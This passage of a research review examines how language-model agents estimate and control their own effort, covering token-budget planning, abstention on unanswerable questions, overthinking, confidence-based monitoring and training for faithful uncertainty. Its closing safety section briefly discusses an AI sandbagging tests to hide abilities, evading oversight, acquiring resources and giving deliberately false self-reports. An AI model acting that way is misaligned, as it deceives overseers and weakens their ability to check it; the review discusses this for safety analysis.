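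No configuration was best on all four benchmarks, and the scores of some varied widely from one to another. In a single round of planning, DeepSeek V3 with extended reasoning had an advisory efficiency of 0.69 on AIME and −0.69 on LiveCodeBench. GLM 5.1 in its standard mode was more consistent, scoring between 0.68 and 0.88 on all four, so planning skill can carry over between subjects.

Extended reasoning generally made the models more accurate but did not reliably improve their planning. In the same round, it raised advisory efficiency in 20 of 40 comparisons of the same model with and without it. The effect varied by subject, with efficiency rising for nine of the ten models on GPQA but only three on LiveCodeBench.

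### Two tests of the cause

To find out why binding allocations did so much harm, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta rescored 1,143 plans, keeping the problems, order and total budget the same but dividing the tokens differently.

| Division of the budget | Efficiency | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own allocations | −0.57 | – |
| Equal shares for all listed problems | −0.13 | 57% |
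| Recorded cost plus 20% | 0.12 | 89% |
| Advisory scoring of the same plans | 0.21 | 100% |

The 89% is less impressive than it looks, because binding and advisory scoring would give the same result if each problem were allotted exactly the amount it was recorded as using. The missing 11% is due only to the 20% margin. The result for equal shares is more informative, since dividing the budget equally requires no knowledge of how much each problem needs, and it still beat the models' own allotments. The models had allotted too little to 80% of the problems they listed, with a median shortfall of a factor of four.

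The pools in the second test contained only problems the model had solved in the first run. Ten configurations planned for these pools at half budget. With binding allocations, efficiency was negative in 66 of 71 pools. The plans allocated less to 79% of the listed problems than the model had used on them in the first run.

This is strong evidence of a control failure. In an ordinary pool, some attempts fail because the problem is too hard for the model, but here the model had already solved every problem, and the budget was large enough to solve at least half of them again. The plans lost points because of how they divided the tokens. The original mistake may still have been in monitoring, since a model that underestimates how many tokens it needs will set its limits too low even if it follows a sensible rule.

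With binding allocations, median efficiency was −1.69 in these pools and −0.92 in normal pools for the same configurations. The lower score doesn't mean the planning was worse. When every problem is solvable, random orders do well, so the gap between random and oracle, which is the denominator of the efficiency score, is small. If random orders solve 15 problems and the oracle solves 20, a plan that solves five scores (5 − 15) / (20 − 15) = −2.

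### How fair is the test?

The random orders did not have to work within binding allocations, so a score of −0.60 does not necessarily mean that the models planned worse than chance. Each problem in a random order could use as many tokens as it had in the first run, as long as the total budget lasted. A planner without self-knowledge would therefore not score zero under binding allocations. Equal shares are a fairer comparison because they are binding too, and the models still did worse with their own allocations than with equal shares.

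The recorded costs and results come from one run and could differ in another. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta repeated the first run, all three attempts at a problem had the same result, solved or unsolved, in 83% of cases. Token costs had a standard deviation of 13% of their mean. That variation is too small to explain a median shortfall of a factor of four. Variation between runs matters more for the advisory scores, because the oracle uses the outcome of the recorded attempt, so even a model that estimated its chances perfectly would usually score below 1.

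Some answers recorded as failures may also have been cut short. In the standard mode, the first run allowed at most 4,096 tokens for problems other than programming. In a later experiment, the researchers told three models to finish each problem within the number of tokens they had allotted to it. GLM 5.1's accuracy on the AIME problems in its plans rose from 10% to 61%. Part of that rise could be luck in a second attempt, but such a large change suggests that GLM could solve many of the problems and had been running out of tokens.

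In the same experiment, the models on most problems exceeded the limits they had set for themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within its limits on 37% of problems, GLM 5.1 on 16% and Kimi K2.5 on 6%.

Perhaps it is odd to expect models to predict their token counts, since they have little reason to learn how many tokens they use. A student used to planning exams in minutes would also do badly if she had to plan one in words. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents predicted their token use before starting, and their predictions had only a weak to moderate correlation with actual use. Some of the information needed for a prediction may not exist until the work begins. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), a linear probe estimated how much text small models still had to write more accurately during the answer than at the end of the prompt.

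But unfamiliar units can't be the whole explanation. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working without a limit, then replayed each run and asked the same model at every step how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were tested in four environments, and in all 20 combinations they underestimated more often than they overestimated. One environment was a simulated warehouse, where the models had to forecast dollars, weeks and storage space instead of tokens.

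The models in that study were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

*AllocBench* (2026) found that leading models could divide a budget in the abstract, but not when they had to decide whether a reusable tool would save more of the budget than building it would use. The arithmetic of budgeting therefore does not seem to be the problem either. A harness could avoid much of the difficulty by recording how much similar tasks have used and setting the limits itself.

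### Questions that have no answer

An agent should put no effort into an impossible task. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise such tasks, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question is how much medicine to give a dog at a dose of 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. A model passes if it declines to give a definite answer, for instance by asking for the weight.

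Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which they were made. When they let one of the reasoning models, s1.1, reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Both kinds of model abstained more often when a system prompt described when to do so. These results suggest that the models had detected more problems than their answers showed, and that the failure was therefore partly one of control.

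The first version of *TRIAGE*, from May 2026, tested whether models leave unanswerable questions out of their plans. It replaced some problems in each pool with GPQA questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues had removed essential context. When a quarter of the pool was unanswerable, Qwen 2.5 32B left out 67% of those questions, while Qwen 3 32B, which reasons at length, left out only 8%. This seems to confirm that reasoning does harm, but the two models also belong to different generations, which may account for some of the gap.

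The revised version covers all 30 configurations and points mostly the other way. In the ten models tested in both modes, extended reasoning raised the average share of unanswerable questions left out from 26% to 47%. A model could achieve a high share by leaving out nearly everything, so Al Nazi and Roy Dipta also computed

discrimination = share of unanswerable questions left out + share of answerable questions included − 1

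A plan that includes every question or none scores 0 for discrimination. With extended reasoning, the average score rose from 0.14 to 0.45, and all ten models improved. They still planned to attempt more than half of the unanswerable questions.

The two results can both be true. Kirichenko and colleagues compared models before and after extra training, while Al Nazi and Roy Dipta compared two modes of the same trained model. Training might make a model too ready to answer, while more time to think helps the same model notice that something is missing. The tasks also differ, because a planner can leave out a question without holding back an answer. The kind of training seems to matter too, since the four Qwen 3 models, tested only with extended reasoning, left out just 2% to 13% of the unanswerable questions.

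More recent evidence from small open models supports Kirichenko and colleagues. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters showed a much larger gap between answering and abstaining than their ordinary counterparts, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The models needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify the missing information, but they kept going and wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones.

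### Spending more than a task needs

Models also keep reasoning after they have done enough to answer a question correctly, which researchers call overthinking. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured this in six open models on mathematics, science and programming. They cut off each piece of reasoning at many points, had the model answer 16 times from each point, and found the earliest point where accuracy peaked. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after that point, and accuracy at the end was 9 percentage points lower than at the peak.

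Both figures are probably too high, because with only 16 answers at each point, some of the peaks are due to chance. With four answers at each point, the figures were higher, at 74.7% and 11 points, which suggests that using more than 16 would lower them.

Guan and colleagues also calculated how well an oracle could do if it set a token limit for each question in advance. It could match the accuracy of full reasoning, about 72%, with 35% of the tokens. With the best possible limits, accuracy would rise only to about 76%. An agent that handles questions one at a time would therefore save many tokens with perfect control over effort but solve few additional problems. Under a shared budget, it could use the saved tokens on other tasks.

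This casts some doubt on what *TRIAGE* measures with binding allocations. Models had to estimate the tokens "required to solve this problem correctly", but their estimates were scored against the tokens they had used. If a model uses 6,000 tokens on a problem that needs 2,500, an estimate of 3,000 is reasonable, yet it scores zero. In the pools of solved problems, the median allocation was 48% of the recorded token use, which would be more than enough if those models overthought as much as the ones Guan and colleagues studied. The models might then have erred less in estimating than in failing to stop. To check this, researchers would have to stop a model when it reached its own limit and ask for an answer.

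A limit set in advance can't be right for every attempt, because the best place to stop varies a good deal between attempts at the same question. An oracle that chose a stopping point for each attempt needed only 14% of the tokens to match full reasoning. But an agent that reconsiders its effort as it works uses tokens to do so. In a small trial, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta let three models revise their plans after each problem. Replanning used about three times as many tokens as solving the problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash earned fewer points than with its original plan.

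## Building and training better control

The models that replanned after each problem relied on the same judgement that had produced their poor plans. One remedy is to move decisions out of the model and into rules that people write, and another is to make the model better at deciding. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) calls metacognition extrinsic when a loop designed by people controls the agent, and intrinsic when the agent controls itself. The distinction depends on who makes the decisions while the agent is running, so an agent that people tell to reflect still has intrinsic metacognition if it makes the resulting decisions itself.

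### The case for letting agents steer themselves

Liu and van der Schaar discuss how agents that improve with experience decide what to practise, how to practise it and whether the practice is working. They give two reasons why a fixed loop can't keep making these decisions well.

A training loop designed for one kind of task may not suit another. STaR, a method from 2022, has a model attempt problems and then trains it on the attempts that reached the right answer. This works for problems with known answers, but people have to design a different method for tasks without them. An agent can also outgrow its loop. If a model learns from work it grades itself, the loop becomes less useful once the model is better at producing solutions than at judging them.

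Liu and van der Schaar's best example of an alternative is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It keeps track of what it can do, chooses its next task and saves each new skill as a short program. Voyager did better than versions with outside guidance, including one that followed a curriculum written by experts. But people had fixed its method of learning in advance, and success in one game is weak evidence that the approach would work elsewhere. Liu and van der Schaar call their evidence preliminary.

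Within a single task, fixed rules have often worked better than the agent's own judgement. Splitting a token budget equally worked better than letting the models allocate it, and choosing skills in a separate step made up for the harm from a long skill list. The argument for intrinsic control is strongest for long-running agents whose work changes in ways nobody planned for.

### Delegating by track record

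Wang and Shu (2026), in *MetaCogAgent*, built an extrinsic loop that decides which of several agents should do a task. Their three agents are copies of GPT-4 with different instructions, one for reasoning, one for retrieval and one for coding. Tasks go to the agents in turn, whatever their content. Before starting, the agent states its confidence, and the system looks up the agent's past success rate in that field:

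confidence = 0.6 × stated confidence + 0.4 × past success rate

If the result is at least 0.5, the agent does the task. Otherwise, the other two agents assess themselves the same way, and the more confident one takes over. If neither reaches 0.5, all three answer and the system weights their votes by confidence.

When an agent's stated confidence and its record differ by more than 0.3, the system raises the threshold by 0.2 times the difference. Suppose the coding agent is 90% confident about a maths task but has succeeded on only 10% of such tasks. Its combined confidence of 0.58 would normally be enough, but the difference of 0.8 raises the threshold to 0.66, so the agent passes the task on.

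After each task, a grader marks the answer 1 or 0, and the system updates the record of the agent that did the work:

new rate = old rate + 0.1 × (mark − old rate)

A success would raise a rate of 0.27 to about 0.34, and a failure would lower it to about 0.24. Wang and Shu tested the system on 700 tasks in five fields, including 100 that combined several fields.

| System | Accuracy | Calls to the model |
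|---|---|---|
| Agents take turns | 61.8% | 700 |
| Tasks go to a random agent | 63.5% | 700 |
| One agent does everything | 65.3% | 700 |
| Keywords decide | 70.2% | 700 |
| Agents confer (AutoGen) | 73.7% | 1,456 |
| All three agents vote | 77.1% | 2,100 |
| MetaCogAgent without delegation | 77.3% | – |
| MetaCogAgent | 82.4% | 1,382 |

Two of these rows should show the same accuracy but don't. Without delegation, each MetaCogAgent agent does whatever task it receives in turn, as in the first row, yet accuracy is 77.3% without delegation and 61.8% in the first row. Depending on which is the right comparison, delegation gained either 36 tasks or 144. The number of calls is also puzzling, because one self-assessment and one attempt per task would take 1,400 calls before any agent consulted another.

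The system's confidence was well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.087. But the formula includes the agent's graded record, so good calibration doesn't show that an agent could tell which tasks within a field it was likely to fail.

The gain might not carry over to ordinary work, where agents seldom get a grade for each answer. Each new field or model would also need a new record. GPT-4 both wrote and attempted the test tasks, and Wang and Shu ran each system only once. They expect delegation to help most when agents differ widely in ability, so a team of different models would be a better test than three copies of the same model.

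### Better monitoring without better results

MetaCogAgent assesses an agent once, before it starts. An earlier system, described by Valiente and Pilly (2024) in *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, does so at every step. In ALFWorld, the text-based household simulation, a model with 7 billion parameters generates five possible continuations. A separate network, trained on the outcomes of past attempts, predicts how likely each one is to succeed, and the agent takes the first step of the highest-scoring one. In one run, the agent had just picked up a bowl that it had to clean. Two continuations that involved picking it up again scored about 0.63, while going to the sink scored 0.87.

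MUSE solved 84% of 134 new tasks, and 90% after five practice attempts at each. Reflexion, an agent that writes itself notes about earlier attempts, went from 45% to 51%. ReAct, a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, solved 35% both times.

Practice greatly improved MUSE's monitoring, raising the network's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.93. The low starting figure suggests that the network's knowledge carried over only weakly to new tasks. The network was the only part of the system that Valiente and Pilly retrained during practice, but there is no sign that its better predictions led to more success. Reflexion, which has no such network, also gained six points from practice, and MUSE kept the same kind of notes as Reflexion. MUSE already had most of its lead before practice, when its predictions were poor, perhaps because Valiente and Pilly had also trained the acting model on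 successful attempts.

A more recent method requires no training. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, have the agent accompany every action with its confidence and an explanation of any doubts. Both stay in its memory, where they can influence later steps. If confidence falls below a threshold, the agent drops the action and generates three new proposals that address the doubt. The harness then scores each action:

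score = (total confidence of the proposals that chose the action) / 3

Suppose two of three proposals are to open the fridge, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and the third is to open a cupboard, with a confidence of 0.95. The fridge scores 0.50 and the cupboard 0.32, so the agent opens the fridge. If the best score is below the threshold and the agent has been working from a shortened history, it consults the full history and tries again.

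The table compares the parts of this method with simpler alternatives on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The last column shows how well an agent's lowest confidence during a run separated successful runs from failed ones.

| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success | ALFWorld AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.6% | 29.3% | 0.667 |
| Reflection without a confidence signal | 66.4% | 33.4% | 0.718 |
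| Voting among several samples | 69.5% | 37.1% | 0.763 |
| Doubts kept in memory | 65.7% | 31.4% | 0.807 |
| Reflection when confidence is low | 72.9% | 38.6% | 0.774 |
| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% | 0.791 |

Keeping doubts in memory produced the best monitoring on ALFWorld but raised success by only about two points. Reflection raised success by more than nine points, so the agent benefited much more when low confidence led it to do something different. But simple voting achieved more than half of the full method's gain on both benchmarks, so part of the improvement may have come from considering several actions rather than from knowing when to reconsider.

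Reflection also often raised confidence more in runs that went on to fail than in those that succeeded, so it can strengthen an agent's belief in a bad plan. On ALFWorld, the full method solved 14.3% of tasks that the plain agent had failed, but failed 3.6% that the plain agent had solved.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a confidence threshold will work. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, warn that standard scores can hide confidence badly scaled for decisions such as handing a task to a person. Even an agent with a perfect AUROC would never ask for help if its confidence always stayed above the threshold.

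The method carries over to other models and tasks. It beat the plain agent with every model Zhang and colleagues compared, including GPT-5.1, and it improved research reports as well as performance on household tasks. It depends on the model's ability to express uncertainty, which is weaker in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

Some useful control needs no self-assessment. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) tested additions to an agent in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. Most of the improvement in success came from a module that catches invalid or outdated actions just before they take effect. Memory alone added little, and more reflection did not reliably help.

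### Turning reasoning into stored behaviours

An agent can also learn procedures from its own work, so that it has less to decide each time. In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) have a model solve a maths problem, criticise its solution, and write down any steps that could be useful again. Each recorded step, called a "behaviour", has a name and a one-line instruction. One behaviour is the inclusion–exclusion principle, which a model used to find the chance that the product of two dice is a multiple of five. It added the chances of a five on each die, then subtracted the chance of two fives, which it would otherwise have counted twice.

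The behaviours go into a handbook. For MATH, a benchmark sorted by topic, the model wrote 785 behaviours from 1,000 training problems, and each new problem came with the behaviours for its topic. For AIME, a competition for strong school students, it wrote 1,457 behaviours from 60 problems set in 2022 and 2023. A search program then supplied the 40 closest behaviours for each 2024 and 2025 problem.

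With the handbook, models used up to 46% fewer tokens, with similar or better accuracy. Qwen3-32B benefited from behaviours that a different model, based on Llama, had written. However, the new problems were similar to those used to build the handbook, and Didolkar and colleagues tested only mathematics.

In another test, a model wrote behaviours based on its own short attempts at a problem, then tried the problem again. Its accuracy was up to 10% higher than when it criticised and revised a single earlier attempt. But it drew the behaviours from 16 attempts, so the extra attempts may have helped as much as the format did. It also used more tokens than when revising.

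The name *Metacognitive Reuse* describes how the handbook is written better than how it is used. The model produces the behaviours by reviewing its own reasoning, but a topic label or a search program determines which ones it receives. The method therefore supplies procedural knowledge but relies on the surrounding system for conditional knowledge, which is knowing when a procedure applies. Didolkar and colleagues suggest training the model to consult the handbook as it works, which would bring back the problem of recognising when it needs help.

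Training can remove the need for a handbook at test time. Didolkar and colleagues trained four models on solutions written with access to the behaviours, and separately trained the same four on ordinary solutions. The first versions were generally more accurate and used fewer tokens, even without access to the behaviours during the test. The two sets of training solutions were almost equally accurate (44.4% and 42.7%), so better answers in the training data can't explain much of the difference. The first versions had learned better reasoning habits, but the experiment did not test whether they had become better at judging their own ability.

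Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, apply a similar idea to agents. Their method turns procedures that recur in successful runs into a library of subroutines. On five tasks involving deduction, rules and planning, it worked better than prompting or storing lessons as prose or code. Learning from successful runs may be an important safeguard, since agents that wrote their own skills for *SkillsBench* did worse than agents with no skills.

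### Rewarding accurate self-judgement

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train the monitoring itself. They aim for faithful confidence, meaning that a model's stated confidence in a sentence matches how consistently it would give the same answer if asked repeatedly, whether or not that answer is correct.

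In ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind, the model writes several answers to a question. Each answer receives a reward, and its advantage is that reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers more likely in proportion to their advantage. Here the reward covers accuracy and format as well as faithfulness.

The new method adds a second-order judgement. It asks the model what share of its confidence statements in an answer are faithful, then compares the prediction with the actual share:

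Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If an answer is more faithful than the group's average, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z, where Z is higher when the model predicts the answer's faithfulness more accurately. Suppose two answers each have a faithfulness advantage of 0.2, and 80% of the confidence statements in each are faithful. If the model predicts 80% for one answer, Z is 1 and the advantage becomes 0.40. If it predicts 30% for the other, Z is 0.75 and the advantage becomes 0.35. Less faithful answers get no boost. If Z were a separate reward, the model could earn it by stating its confidence badly and correctly predicting that it had done so.

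Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 factual questions and tested them on ten sets of questions, including some on mathematics and science. A faithfulness score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% |
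| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | With metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% |

The gain carried over well to new subjects, and both models scored above 0.8 on every set of questions. During training, the models also got better at predicting their own faithfulness. This is a real improvement in monitoring, although half of Llama's total gain came from a preliminary stage that taught the output format.

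It is less clear that the self-judgement caused the improvement. Even a prediction that is wrong by 50 points multiplies the advantage by 1.75, so the method gives much more weight to faithfulness however well the model judges itself. With formulas that penalised poor self-judgement more heavily, Llama's faithfulness fell to between 0.62 and 0.77. Comparing the method with a version that doubled the advantage of every above-average answer would show how much the self-judgement adds.

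Faithful confidence gives no warning of a mistake that the model makes every time, a weakness that Yax and colleagues also found in consistency.

Liu and colleagues trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the benefit to stronger models is unknown. Stronger models do have room to improve, since GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help.

The experiment did not test whether the models made better decisions as a result. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* gives some reason to expect that they could. It found directions in the model's activations that reflected uncertainty about an answer, and changing the activations along those directions changed how readily the model delegated. Monitoring signals can therefore influence control, but the model may not use them well. *SkillGate* gives better evidence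 that training improves control, since a separate reward for choosing the right skill accounted for half of the gain in success.

### What better control would mean for safety

An agent that can foresee failure can stop before it does damage, or ask for help while there is still time to use it. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the example of a medical system that lacks key information about a patient. It should say it doesn't know and refer the case to a clinician instead of giving a confident, unsupported answer. In the contract experiment, the models were averse to losses and took far fewer risks when their confidence fell a little, so small improvements in an agent's forecasts might prevent many overreaching actions.

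A request for help is useful only if someone receives it and can act on it. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, argue that a system's signals about itself also need a clear interface, a place in the workflow and someone accountable for the response. Too many requests would also be a problem. When Zhang and colleagues raised their threshold from 0.9 to 0.95, the agent checked even trivial steps, and costs rose steeply for little extra success. A person who had to answer every request might start approving them without reading them.

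The same foresight could make a harmful agent more effective. Barkan and colleagues point out that an AI aiming for a particular score on a test, perhaps to hide its abilities, must know which questions it can answer. If it is overconfident, it will score lower than it intended. They also mention attempts to evade oversight or acquire resources, where failure can have bad consequences for the AI or its user. An agent that could tell which attempts would fail could avoid them, whether the harmful aim was its own or its user's.

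Overconfidence may therefore offer some protection at present, but this protection is unreliable because an overconfident agent attempts more harmful actions, and some of them may succeed. Its failures do at least warn its operators, who would get fewer warnings from an agent that acted only when it expected to succeed.

Liu and van der Schaar propose that people and agents share control. People would set the goals and limits, and agents would manage their own learning within them, gaining more freedom as they proved trustworthy. They warn that a self-improving agent left entirely to itself could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values.

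Such an arrangement would still depend partly on the agent's reports about itself, which could be mistaken or deliberately false. Operators could check these reports against an outside record like MetaCogAgent's. If an agent said it couldn't do a kind of task it had often completed, the operators would have a reason to investigate.
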